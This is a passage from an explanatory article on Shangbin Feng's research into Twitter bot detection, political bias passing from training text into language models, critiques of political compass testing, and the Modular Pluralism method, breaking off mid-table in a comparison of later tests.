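# Shangbin Feng on political bias and pluralistic alignment in language models

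## Who is Shangbin Feng, and what has he worked on?

Shangbin Feng is a PhD student at the University of Washington who studies language models, programs trained on text to predict words. His best-known papers trace how political leanings pass from training text into these models, and use small models representing particular communities to help a large model reflect more than one set of values. He also argues for what he calls model collaboration, in which many models, trained by different people on different data, work together on tasks that developers now give to a single model. He told the Allen School, the university's computer science school, that the aim is that "everyone everywhere could have a say in the future of AI".

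Feng comes from Yichang, China, according to *Shangbin Feng*, a profile by NVIDIA, which awarded him one of his fellowships. He began publishing in 2021 at Xi'an Jiaotong University, where he worked with Minnan Luo and directed the LUD lab, whose members wrote a series of papers on Twitter bots. A June 2022 paper lists both Xi'an Jiaotong and the University of Washington as his affiliations and marks the end of his term as director, so he probably moved to Washington around then. His doctoral advisor is Yulia Tsvetkov, a professor at the Allen School. He has also continued to work with Luo, and two papers from 2024 list both professors as coauthors.

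The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the leading conference on language processing, gave the paper on political leanings a Best Paper Award in 2023. Feng's work on abstention, in which a model declines to answer when it probably lacks the knowledge, won an Outstanding Paper Award in 2024. He has also won fellowships from IBM (2024), the trading firm Jane Street (2025) and NVIDIA (2026). On his website, Feng still describes himself as a PhD student and lists his interests as model collaboration, "social NLP" (the processing of language as people use it in society), and networks and structures.

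Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts words well. Fine-tuning trains the model further for a particular task or type of text. Alignment is later training that makes the model follow instructions and human preferences. A downstream task is a practical use of the resulting model, such as detecting hate speech. Many large language models (LLMs) are black boxes to researchers, who can send queries and read the replies but can't access the weights because the company keeps them private. Researchers therefore can't fix such a model by changing its weights, which helps explain why Feng so often adds something to a model from outside.

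### Bots and misinformation

Feng's earliest papers are about detecting Twitter bots, which are accounts run by programs rather than people. Early detectors used profile data such as follower counts, and later ones used the text of tweets. Bot operators adapted by tampering with the profile data and mixing malicious posts with ordinary tweets stolen from real users. Feng and his co-authors turned to an account's place in the network of who follows whom, which bot operators control less fully.

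There was hardly any public data for testing this. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) built *TwiBot-20*, which they believed to be the first public bot dataset to record who follows whom. They started from prominent accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sports, such as Nancy Pelosi's and Amazon's, and from people who commented under those accounts' tweets, then moved outward along follow links for up to three steps. They collected 229,573 users and 33.5 million tweets. Five crowd workers labelled each account in a subset, and the researchers settled doubtful cases themselves, sometimes by sending the account a simple question and reading the reply.

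Existing detectors did far worse on TwiBot-20 than on a dataset from 2017. The accuracy of Botometer, a public tool, fell from 96% to 56%, and that of the most accurate detector in the comparison fell from 98% to 82%. The researchers took this as a sign that bots had evolved. Labelling errors may also explain some of the drop, since the same group later criticised crowd labelling as noisy.

Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) collected data on a million users for the successor, *TwiBot-22*, and changed the labelling method. Specialists in bot detection labelled 1,000 accounts, with five specialists judging each one. Eight hand-written rules and seven trained classifiers then produced guesses for the rest, and a statistical program combined the guesses into one label per account. The final labels were right for 90.5% of the specialist-judged accounts that the team had set aside for testing. *A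 Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) still described the dataset as nearly five times larger than the next largest of its kind.

The team ran 35 detectors on nine datasets, and the top five on both TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22 all used the network. Those detectors also read text and profile data, so the researchers tested the network's contribution by removing that component from six detectors. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged accounts that are bots with the share of bots caught, fell for all six on both datasets, though often by very little. BotRGCN, a detector that Feng had published with Luo and others in 2021, showed the clearest drop, from 57.5 to 41.2 out of 100 on TwiBot-22. The full version of BotRGCN also had the highest accuracy on that dataset, 79.7%, but accuracy is a weak guide there because about 86% of the accounts carry a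 human label. Its F1 of 57.5 means that it missed many bots or wrongly flagged many people.

In *What Does the Bot Say?* (2024), Feng, Wan and colleagues used language models to detect social media bots. They turned each account into several plain-text versions, one with the profile data, one with the posts, and others with a description of the account's neighbours in the network. A model judged each version separately, and a majority vote decided whether the account was a bot. With 16 solved examples in the query and no further training, the models mostly trailed the best older detectors. After fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled accounts, ChatGPT reached an F1 of 0.79 on TwiBot-22, compared with 0.73 for the best earlier detector, a relative gain of 9.1%. On TwiBot-20 the gain was 2.6%. Earlier detectors had learned from about 8,000 labelled accounts in TwiBot-20 and 700,000 in TwiBot-22, so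 fine-tuning required far less human labelling, although a language model costs much more to run. The models tested date from early 2024 or before. The paper also found that language models can help bots evade existing detectors.

Two other papers from that year concern the content of posts and articles. *DELL* (Wan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used language models to generate reader reactions to a news article and explain features such as its tone and framing, then passed the results to classifiers. It beat the strongest earlier method on each of seven datasets, by between 1.5% and 16.8% in F1. *Stumbling Blocks* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested popular detectors of machine-generated text against attacks such as editing and paraphrasing, which reduced performance by 35% on average.

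### Political text

While still in Xi'an, Feng also worked on identifying the political leaning of news articles, a topic closer to the work he later became known for. When an article criticises several officials by name, a reader who knows that they are Republicans, mostly from conservative states, will recognise a liberal stance even if the article never mentions a party. A program that has only the words can infer little from the names. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2021) used an example of this kind in *KGAP* to argue that a classifier needs the same background knowledge as the reader.

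They supplied it as a knowledge graph, a store of facts that each link two things by a relation, such as a senator to a party. The graph covered American politics of the previous decade, with 1,071 entities and 10,703 facts taken from Wikipedia and from the scorecards on legislators published by the labour federation AFL-CIO and the conservative group Heritage Action. They then turned each article into a small network, with one point for the headline, one for each paragraph and one for each entity mentioned in a paragraph. A neural network passes information along the links, so the representation of a paragraph picks up facts about the people named in it. It then chooses the label from the average over all paragraphs.

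KGAP classified 89.56% of articles correctly on SemEval, a set of 645 articles in two classes, compared with 86.21% for the best earlier method. The political facts probably account for less of this improvement than the comparison suggests. RoBERTa, the general language model that KGAP uses to encode the text, reached 87.08% without outside knowledge, according to a comparison published the following year in *KCD* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2022). The facts and the network therefore added about two and a half points on SemEval, and between 0.7 and 1.6 points on AllSides, a set of 10,385 articles. KGAP got most of the benefit with only 10 to 20% of its facts in place. Performance then levelled off, though it often rose again once the graph was complete.

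KCD uses background knowledge that requires connecting several facts. One example in the paper is an article on the site Daily Kos about the Trump campaign's remarks on WikiLeaks and Hillary Clinton, where it helps to know that Clinton and Trump belonged to opposite parties and ran against each other. To find such background, the program follows random paths through the knowledge graph from each entity in a paragraph. It turns each path into a sentence and gives more weight to the sentences relevant to the paragraph. It also uses the article's topic, sentiment, and tense, and whether the paragraph quotes anyone.

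Accuracy on SemEval rose to 90.87%. It dropped to 87.29% without the chains of facts, hardly better than RoBERTa alone, and to 88.22% without the textual cues. It seems that each addition helps little by itself and that the two together help more than the sum of their separate gains. These differences call for some caution, because a percentage point on 645 articles is only six or seven articles.

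In *PAR* (2022), Feng, Tan and colleagues applied the same method to politicians themselves. They learned a numerical representation of each political actor from social context and expert knowledge, and used it for other tasks in computational political science. *KALM* (2023), written during Feng's time at the University of Washington, extended the use of outside knowledge to long documents. It adds that knowledge at three levels (the local passage, the whole document and the global context) and shares information between them.

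In a later paper, *P3Sum*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that existing summarisers changed the political stance of news articles in more than half of their summaries. They built a system that uses a classifier to check a summary's political leaning at each step of writing and corrects it when it departs from the article's. This system kept the original stance up to 13.7% more often than other systems did.

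### What single models get wrong

A third group of papers, nearly all from 2023 and 2024, studies the mistakes of individual language models. The findings describe models much weaker than those of 2026, so they are best read as a record of what Feng was reacting to.

In *FactKB* (2023), Feng, Balachandran and colleagues built a model that judges whether a summary is factually correct. They first strengthened the model with facts from knowledge bases, an approach similar to KGAP's. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2024), by Wang, Feng and colleagues, addresses cases where a document contradicts what a model learned in pretraining, such as when the document names a company's new chief executive and the model learned the old one's name. It argues that the model should detect the conflict, then identify the disputed information, and then give both answers so that the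 user can decide, rather than always favoring one source.

Even when a model has the facts, it may fail to combine them. In *Knowledge Crosswords*, Ding, Feng and colleagues (2024) wrote 2,101 problems that work somewhat like crosswords. Each is a network of facts with gaps, and the answers must satisfy all the constraints at once. For example, a small problem might ask for a film and its director, given the prize the film won, the city where the director was born and an actor who worked with both. The first film that comes to mind may fit the prize but not the city, so the solver has to go back and try another, which isn't needed for ordinary questions that lead from one fact to the next. The models struggled as the networks grew and when the wrong options were similar in meaning to the right ones, though the paper included prompting methods designed to help.

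Feng has also worked on graph problems, which involve networks of points joined by links. A typical example is finding the shortest route between two points. NLGraph, the benchmark in *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (2023) by Wang, Feng and colleagues, states such problems in ordinary sentences. The models of the time showed some ability on the simpler problems but could not solve the most advanced ones.

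An obvious response is to fine-tune a model on many artificial graph problems, which a computer can easily produce and check. *Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), of which Feng was a lead author, presents NLGift, a set of tests for whether a model trained this way learns to reason about graphs or only learns the surface patterns of the exercises. The researchers trained two models, then tested them on problems increasingly different from the training data. Changing the wording or numbers did fairly little harm, but the training helped little when the test required a different kind of reasoning or used a real task that implicitly involved a network. A model can therefore do very well on the artificial problems and still gain almost nothing of practical use.

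Alignment looked the most promising for real tasks among the three remedies that the 2024 paper tried, and a follow-up developed it further. Direct fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce worked solutions. In *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead let the model attempt the artificial problems and rewarded it, in one version for a correct answer and in another for sound intermediate steps. They then tested it on artificial problems and on real tasks such as planning and questions that need several facts. It improved on the earlier methods by an average of 12.9% across five datasets. So the artificial problems were usable, and the way models were trained on them had caused much of the earlier trouble. However, rewarding the steps beat rewarding the answer only on artificial problems, not on real tasks, and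 the models still struggled to combine skills and to produce steps that explain their answers.

Feng's group has tried to fill gaps in models through better training, and also by connecting other components to a model without changing it. In a recent example, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), including Feng, trained models on 12,290 facts recently added to Wikipedia for *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?*. Models that predict each word from the words before it, as most modern LLMs do, memorised the facts with 23% lower accuracy than models that use the words on both sides. When the researchers connected a set of these two-sided models to an LLM as an external store of knowledge, accuracy rose by up to 29.1%.

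KGAP represented outside knowledge as a graph. Feng's *Knowledge Card* (2023) instead used a group of small models to supply facts, and *Modular Pluralism* (2024) used small models trained on the texts of different communities to represent values. The work on news articles led to a separate line of research. A classifier that judges a text's political leaning relies on a language model, which may have its own leaning because it also learned from political text. Feng set out to measure that leaning in his prize-winning 2023 paper.

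## Do political leanings pass from training text into language models and their uses?

Political leanings can pass from training text into language models and their uses, at least in the fairly small models that Feng's team retrained, though most of the shifts were modest. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) measured the leanings of existing models, trained two of them further on partisan text, and then built hate speech and misinformation detectors from the retrained models. Later studies have raised doubts about the measurement and added evidence on how leanings get from text into models and from models into detectors.

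### Giving a model the political compass test

The political compass test is an online questionnaire of 62 statements on subjects such as the economy, religion, sex and national pride. Respondents choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree" for each statement, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives an economic score from -10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from -10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian).

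Feng's team put these statements to 14 language models and some of their variants, ranging from BERT, an early model that fills in missing words, to GPT-4. One statement was that a company's only social responsibility is to make a profit for its shareholders. The researchers gave RoBERTa, a model of the same type as BERT, a prompt containing the statement and the sentence "I ... with this statement", in which it had to fill in the verb. They took the ten most probable words and added up the probabilities of words like "agree" and "support", then did the same for words like "disagree" and "oppose". If the two sums came to 0.6 and 0.4 after rescaling, the answer counted as "agree". If agreement led by more than 0.3, as with 0.7 against 0.3, it counted as "strongly agree".

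GPT-type models write text, so the team gave them the statement and asked for a response. GPT-3 Davinci agreed with it, while the smaller GPT-3 Ada wrote that it was "no longer considered true". A second program, a stance detector, judged whether each reply agreed or disagreed. The team collected ten replies per statement, dropped those the detector classified with less than 90% confidence, and averaged the rest. Agreement with this statement moves the economic score to the right.

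Three graduate students checked the detector by labelling 110 replies. They found a clear stance in 80, and the detector was right on 97% of those. Its confidence averaged 0.90 on the clear replies and 0.76 on the other 30, which is why the team used confidence as a filter. But this filter tends to remove replies that weigh both sides, so the method is poorly suited to detecting when a model is neutral on a question.

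The models fell in all four quadrants of the political compass. BERT and its variants were generally more socially conservative than the GPT models. The researchers suggested that early models learned much of their language from books, while later ones learned from the web, where text tends to be more liberal. They also suggested that human feedback may have affected the newer GPT models. Scores were on average 2.97 points from zero on the social axis and only 0.87 on the economic axis.

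### Training on partisan text

BERT and GPT-4 differ in nearly everything, so a difference in their political leanings could have many causes. Feng and colleagues therefore further pretrained RoBERTa and GPT-2 on six corpora, made up of left, centre and right text from both news and Reddit. Feng later reused these corpora for his small community models. They sorted the news by the ratings of AllSides, a site that classifies outlets by leaning, and the Reddit posts by lists of left-leaning and right-leaning forums. The centre Reddit corpus came from forums that are not about politics. They used a classifier to remove posts that looked hateful, because they wanted to test whether ordinary, acceptable text could produce a leaning.

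Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest change the paper reports came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to -3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news changed it by 0.64. News had the larger effect on the economic score, changing it by 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit. The team guesses that this is because news covers economic matters more, while political argument on social media is mostly about social issues.

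They also split each corpus at January 20, 2017, the day Donald Trump took office, and trained separate models on the earlier and later parts. In most cases the later text left the model further from the centre, which fits the evidence that American politics had become more polarised. One exception was RoBERTa trained on right-leaning Reddit, which was economically further left when trained on the later posts, possibly because of anti-establishment feeling on the right. At least for Reddit, the later corpora were also larger, so some of the extra movement may come from extra training text. The left-leaning Reddit corpus had about 238,000 posts from before the split and 558,000 from after.

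The researchers worried that someone could make an extremely partisan model by training it for longer, so they trained RoBERTa on more data and with more passes through the data. Its economic scores stayed near the centre and its social scores moved somewhat, but neither approached the extremes of 10 or -10. The researchers warned that other methods might still succeed, and decided not to release their most partisan models.

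### Detectors built on partisan models

In the last step, the researchers fine-tuned five versions of RoBERTa (the original and the four trained on left or right text) to detect hate speech and misinformation. They used the same task data and settings for every version, so any difference between the detectors should come from the partisan text or from chance variation between training runs.

Overall the differences were small. The paper measures them in balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each of the two classes. On the main hate speech dataset, all five versions scored between 88.3 and 88.8. The gap was wider on misinformation, where the original scored 88.80, the left-news version 88.61 and the right-Reddit version 86.01.

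The hate speech data also record which group each post targets, and here the versions came apart a little more:

| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.93 | 89.84 | 88.81 | 88.03 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 89.96 | 88.91 | 88.43 |
| Women | 86.81 | 87.42 | 86.44 | 86.03 |
| Christians | 87.82 | 87.65 | 89.62 | 87.65 |
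| Men | 85.63 | 86.20 | 86.93 | 83.69 |
| White people | 86.22 | 85.13 | 86.35 | 86.86 |

According to the paper's summary, left-leaning models were better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and right-leaning models were better at detecting it against dominant groups such as men and white people. The results support the first claim well but the second less so, because the right-Reddit version had the lowest score of all on hate speech against men, and only the right-news version outscored the left-leaning ones there.

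In the paper's appendix, the right-Reddit version caught the largest share of hate speech against Black people, Muslims, Jews and women of the four partisan versions, but it also raised the most false alarms in proportion to its flags. On hate speech against Black people, it caught 87.4% of the hateful posts, compared with 84.7% for the left-news version, but only 76.4% of the posts it flagged were hateful, compared with 82.4% for left-news. The scores above therefore don't show that right-leaning detectors overlook hatred of minorities, although both right-leaning versions missed one of the paper's examples, a racist post about "race mixing". A moderation system built on right-Reddit would mainly wrong these groups by removing harmless posts, which is still unfair but calls for a different remedy than missed hate speech would.

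In misinformation detection, left-leaning versions of RoBERTa were stricter with false stories from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with outlets such as CNN and the New York Times. Right-leaning versions did the reverse. For example, both left-leaning versions accepted an inaccurate text quoting Bernie Sanders on water prices in Flint, and both right-leaning versions accepted one quoting Trump on crime, while the original RoBERTa got both right. Some single-outlet figures probably rest on very few articles. Precision for National Review is 90.00 for three versions and 81.82 for the fourth, consistent with nine correct flags out of ten and nine out of eleven.

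Feng's team proposed combining the partisan models rather than removing political text from training data, which could amount to censorship and shut people out of political debate. The ensemble reached a balanced accuracy of 90.88 on misinformation detection, compared with 88.61 for the best single partisan model, and it also improved both hate speech results. Combining several classifiers often helps even when they have no political differences, because their errors partly cancel. The paper compares the ensemble only with single models and not with, say, four versions of RoBERTa trained on neutral text, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the variety of perspectives. The ensemble also takes more computation to run, and people may have to decide cases where its models disagree.

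The researchers list other limits. The compass test centres on Western debates, and critics have called its scoring unclear and its statements vague. Its two scores can't describe a model that is liberal on one issue and conservative on another. The choice of minority groups reflects an American setting, and the team says its own politics may have influenced the analysis.

### How far to trust the scores

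Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues later examined the compass test more closely in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They reviewed 12 works that had used it on language models, ten of which told the model to pick one of the four answers. When they left out that instruction, several GPT models gave no valid answers, and even the most compliant of the ten models they tested failed to choose on about a quarter of the statements. In most of the invalid replies that the researchers read, the model said it had no opinions, and in 63% it argued for both sides. If a model takes a side only when told to choose, that side is weak evidence of a political leaning.

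Feng's paper is one of two in the review that let models answer freely, so the objection about forced answers applies less to it. But his filter removed unclear replies, and some of those may have been neutral, which raises a similar problem.

The objection about wording applies more directly. Röttger and colleagues changed only the opening question, for example by asking for a model's opinion of a statement instead of how it "perceives" the statement. GPT-3.5 moved from -1.5 to -3.2 on the economic score and from -1.9 to -4.4 on the social score. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump as the test's website placed them in 2020. Feng's appendix does report robustness tests on four models, using seven versions of the prompt and six ways of paraphrasing the statements. It describes the results as "moderately stable", with GPT-3 Davinci the most consistent.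 Röttger's team did not consider these tests, or anyone else's, conclusive.

Changing a few words moved GPT-3.5 by about three points in total, more than most of the shifts that Feng's team produced by training. The team measured each model the same way before and after training, which removes part of the uncertainty about wording, and the shifts mostly went in the expected direction. RoBERTa's six-point move after training on left-leaning Reddit is hard to attribute to wording, but a half-point shift after training on news could easily be noise.

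Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, object to the compass test itself. Its makers have published little about how they developed or tested it, some statements are loaded, and at least one, on whether astrology explains things accurately, has no obvious political content. The researchers gave 11 models both the test and items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades, in 30 wordings. Models trained to follow instructions leaned left on the survey items too, but the compass test exaggerated the leaning of some, including GPT-3.5.

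Faulborn and colleagues also tried Feng's stance detector, but it performed poorly on their data. Fine-tuning it on 1,320 hand-labelled replies roughly doubled its F1 score, to 0.93. The 97% in Feng's paper counts only replies with a clear stance, whereas Faulborn and colleagues also had to recognise neutral and unrelated ones, so the two results need not conflict. But the 97% is weak evidence of how well the detector handles the full range of replies.

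The most thorough test so far is *Navigating the digital spectrum*, by Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026). They gave the questionnaire to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. For each model and condition, they sampled 300 configurations, varying the language, the instructions, the labels and order of the answers, and other details. Changing the language alone often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Averaged over these variations, the larger models still scored as left-libertarian.

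Debevc and colleagues also show why a score near zero need not mean that a model is centrist. A model that guesses at random scores near zero because its answers cancel out. So does a model that always picks the first option, because the researchers reversed the order of the options in half of the tests. To tell such models from moderate ones, they counted how often a model's most likely answer to each statement pointed in the left-libertarian direction. The smallest Gemma model scored 50%, the rate expected by chance, so its central position reflects a failure to respond to the content. The largest Gemma model scored about 70%.

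Debevc's team calculated that answering "strongly disagree" to every statement gives an economic score of about zero and a social score of 4.36. The older models in Feng's study also had small economic scores and larger social ones. A habit of agreeing or disagreeing regardless of the statement could explain part of that pattern, although nobody seems to have checked this for those models.

### Evidence from other studies

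Feng's team changed the training text and observed how the model changed. This is good evidence of cause and effect, but it comes from small models and text chosen for its slant. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied the same connection by sampling the data that developers used for three families of open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They had language models classify each document. In a 2026 revision, they report that left-leaning documents were between 1.66 and 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones, depending on the dataset. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents leaned either way. In the data for later training, that share was lower but the imbalance was greater.

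The researchers then compared the positions in each dataset with those of the model trained on it, across eight policy issues such as migration and welfare. The correlation averaged 0.88, though for Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues say that this is an association. The positions in the pretraining datasets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably match another model's data almost as well as its own. The study makes it plausible that the leaning of current models begins in pretraining, since OLMo 3 already showed it before any later training, but the study can't show that different data would have produced a different model.

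*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict Feng. The researchers fine-tuned four models on eight datasets, one political and one neutral for each of four tasks, and collected 2,693 test results. Fine-tuning changed the scores, but neutral material such as film reviews and mathematics problems changed them about as often as political material. They conclude that the political content of the data made no difference.

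The detailed results from Kamal and colleagues are less clear-cut than their conclusion, which rests on how many tasks showed a significant shift and not on the size or direction of the shifts. When Gemma learned to classify news articles, its social score moved by 2.00 points, compared with 0.35 when it learned to classify film reviews. Many other direct comparisons between political and neutral training were also significant. More importantly, they did not separate left-leaning from right-leaning text, so they could not test Feng's claim that left-leaning text moves a model left and right-leaning text moves it right. They do show that a changed score after training does not prove that a model has absorbed a political view. The stronger evidence in Feng's paper is the contrast between left and right corpora.

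There is less evidence about the step from model to detector. Debevc's team used part of the same hate speech data as Feng, but gave the models political personas through instructions, such as to answer as a Marxist. These personas had large effects on the questionnaire, where one Gemma model's economic score ranged from -7.42 to 6.94. Their effect on hate speech detection was modest. The predicted probability of hate varied across personas with a standard deviation of at most about 0.13. The group a post targeted and the model used had more effect than the persona.

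This test used prompting, and a model that plays a role for one query may behave differently from one whose weights were changed by partisan training. The figure also pools all ten target groups. Feng's team found small differences overall too, and larger ones only within groups, so the two results are compatible. The finding about groups still comes mainly from one model, RoBERTa, and one set of experiments.

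### Effects on readers

After the work on classifiers, Feng co-wrote two papers on text that people read. One of them, P3Sum, is about summaries that change an article's political stance. Someone who reads only the summary can't easily notice the change.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a slanted model changes what people decide. In the study, 299 Democrats and Republicans talked with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot while forming opinions on little-known political topics and dividing a city's budget between public services. Those with a slanted chatbot tended to move towards its position, even when it conflicted with their own party's. People who said they knew more about AI moved somewhat less. The researchers used instructions to slant the chatbots, so the experiment did not test whether the weaker leanings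 that models pick up in pretraining would have the same effect.

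## How can small community models help a large model reflect many groups?

Small models trained on the texts of different communities can write comments from several perspectives, which a large model can summarise, choose between or average over. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) built such a system from the partisan corpora of the 2023 study. The system improved most scores in their tests. In later tests by other researchers, asking a large model for several perspectives often worked as well or better.

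### The averaged preference

In alignment, people usually compare a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If 60% of raters like one answer and 40% like another, training favours the first, and the second may almost disappear. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues argue in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) that this treats disagreement between people as noise around an average.

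They also compared models' answers with people's survey answers before and after alignment. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when the same share of each group's answers goes to each option and grows as the shares differ. On questions from international opinion surveys, Llama 2 13B's distance from American answers was 0.37 before alignment and 0.53 after. Nearly all the other models they tested also moved away from the human answers, partly because aligned models put most of their probability on one option even where people are divided.

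Another difficulty arises before training. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a model's default answers are so similar that raters' choices between them reveal little about how their preferences differ.

A developer who finds that a model neglects some group could retrain it, but retraining is expensive, especially if it has to be repeated for each group. Feng's team therefore looked for a way to add perspectives without retraining, one that would also work for black-box models.

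### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and his co-authors distinguish three things people might want from a pluralistic model. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

Under Overton pluralism, the model presents all the reasonable positions, such as expanding the streets widely, expanding them with exemptions, or keeping things as they are. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views the public finds acceptable. Under steerable pluralism, the model answers from a perspective the user requests. If asked to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, it should reason consistently from that priority. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 50% of residents want a wide expansion,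 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should give those answers in the same proportions.

Each goal has its own problems. Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and a loose standard puts weak positions on par with strong ones. Steering a model towards a broad label can make it produce a stereotype. A distributional model needs a reference population, and it will repeat harmful opinions as often as that population holds them.

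A model can also match the views of a whole population while making large errors about the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size support a proposal at rates of 80% and 20%, but a model predicts 20% and 80%. Actual and predicted support are both 50% overall, so the model looks perfect although it is badly wrong about both groups.

### How Modular Pluralism works

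Feng's team took six copies of Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, and fine-tuned each on one of the six partisan corpora (left, centre and right text from news and from Reddit). They used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. When a user sends a query, each of these community language models writes a comment on it. The large model receives the comments as ordinary text, so nobody needs access to its weights. How the system uses the comments depends on the kind of pluralism.

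In the Overton mode, the large model gets the query with all six comments and summarises them in its answer. One of the paper's examples is about taking down the online forum 4chan. One comment called this a violation of free speech, another pointed out that the owners of a private platform can remove what they like, and a third warned that users would move to more hidden sites. The final answer includes all three points.

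In the steerable mode, the large model is prompted to choose the comment that best reflects the requested attribute, such as a value or a political party. It then uses that comment to answer the query.

In the distributional mode, the large model answers the question once for each comment, and the system records the probability of each possible answer. It then combines these distributions:

d = Σ w_i d_i

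Here d_i is the model's distribution of answers given comment i, and w_i is the weight of that community. The weights add up to 1 and could represent, for example, the shares of Democrats, Republicans and independents among registered voters. Suppose three communities have weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the model's probabilities of agreeing with a statement are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 given their respective comments. The combined probability is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.53. By default, the researchers weighted all six models equally, so they did not adjust the balance of left, centre and right to match each country's population.

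This last mode needs the probabilities of the large model's possible next words, which not every company makes available. The other two modes need only text.

### Results of the 2024 tests

The team tested *Modular Pluralism* with Llama 2 in three sizes, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), all far weaker than current models. They used aligned and unaligned versions of each and ran six tasks from four datasets. They compared the system with three alternatives: the large model alone, the large model with a prompt asking for diverse values and perspectives, and a "mixture of experts", in which the large model picks one community model and uses only its comment.

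To test Overton pluralism, Feng and colleagues used 3,132 situations from Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists the values relevant to each situation. A separate program checked whether at least one sentence in the answer expressed each value. The share of values covered rose by an average of 68.5% in relative terms. For Llama 2 13B, it rose from 17.1% to 29.4%, a relative gain of 72%, but the answers still missed most of the listed values. For the smaller Llama 2 7B, it fell from 16.8% to 15.0%, perhaps because combining six comments well takes a more capable model.

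These levels depend heavily on the checking program. With a different program, ChatGPT's measured coverage was 55% instead of 29%, although Modular Pluralism still beat the alternatives.

Five people also compared 100 pairs of ChatGPT answers, and GPT-4 compared 600. Both more often chose the Modular Pluralism answer as more pluralistic. In the paper's text, Modular Pluralism leads prompting, its closest competitor, by 45.8% with the human judges and 16.5% with GPT-4. The chart's caption lists the two numbers in the opposite order, so it is unclear how strongly the human judges preferred Modular Pluralism.

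The gains in steering were smaller. On OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions, the model had to pick the most common answer among people with a given attribute, such as a level of education. Aligned ChatGPT was right 53.1% of the time alone and 56.4% with the community models, a relative gain of about 6%. Averaged over ChatGPT and Llama 2 13B, the relative gain was largest for political party, which makes sense for community models trained on political text. On a second task, ChatGPT had to judge whether a given value supports an action, opposes it, or could do either. Its accuracy rose from 65.9% with prompting to 73.0% with the community models.

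For distributional pluralism, the system reduced the distance between the model's answers and national survey answers by 14.9% on average. With aligned ChatGPT, the distance was 0.316, compared with 0.390 for the best alternative. The system also did better on moral dilemmas, where the target was near-certainty in clear cases and an even split in ambiguous ones.

Some of this improvement may come from averaging six distributions, not from the communities themselves. Averaging spreads the probability over more options, which brings an overconfident model closer to a divided public whatever the comments contain. The entropy of aligned ChatGPT's answers, a measure of their spread, rose from 0.40 to 0.71. But the unaligned version's distance from the survey answers also fell, from 0.335 to 0.274, even though its entropy hardly changed. Spreading the probability therefore probably explains only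 part of the gain.

### How the large model uses the comments

The community models can help only if the large model uses what they write. The final answers reflected only 51.2% of comments in at least one sentence. The figure was 57.7% for the Reddit models and 44.7% for the news models, with no significant difference between left, centre and right. About a third of the sentences in the final answers matched no comment.

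The researchers see these additions as useful because a capable model can supply perspectives that the comments lack. However, this means the large model's own leaning may affect which perspectives reach the user. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes a related risk, that an interface may turn varied outputs back into a single voice.

Running more models also takes more computation. The team estimates that six community models would add about 10.4% to the computation of GPT-4, if GPT-4 is about as large as Llama 3 405B. For steering, they estimate an increase of only 1.7%, assuming that just one community model has to run. But in the method as described, all six write comments before the large model chooses one. The estimate also leaves out the large model's extra computation in the distributional mode, where it has to answer six times. When the main model is Llama 2 13B, the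 six community models together are more than three times its size.

### Later tests

In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) tested the system on health questions, such as whether to refuse a vaccination, using Feng's community models and the same kind of coverage measure. The table shows the share of values covered by three aligned models that appear in both studies.

| Model and test | Alone | With prompting | With Modular Pluralism |
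|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original test | 16.8% | 13.7% | 15.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, VITAL | 20.8% | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, original test | 21.3% | 31.1% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, VITAL | 18.9% | 27.4% | 24.5% |
| Gemma 7B, original test | 26.5% | 27.9% | 37.6% |
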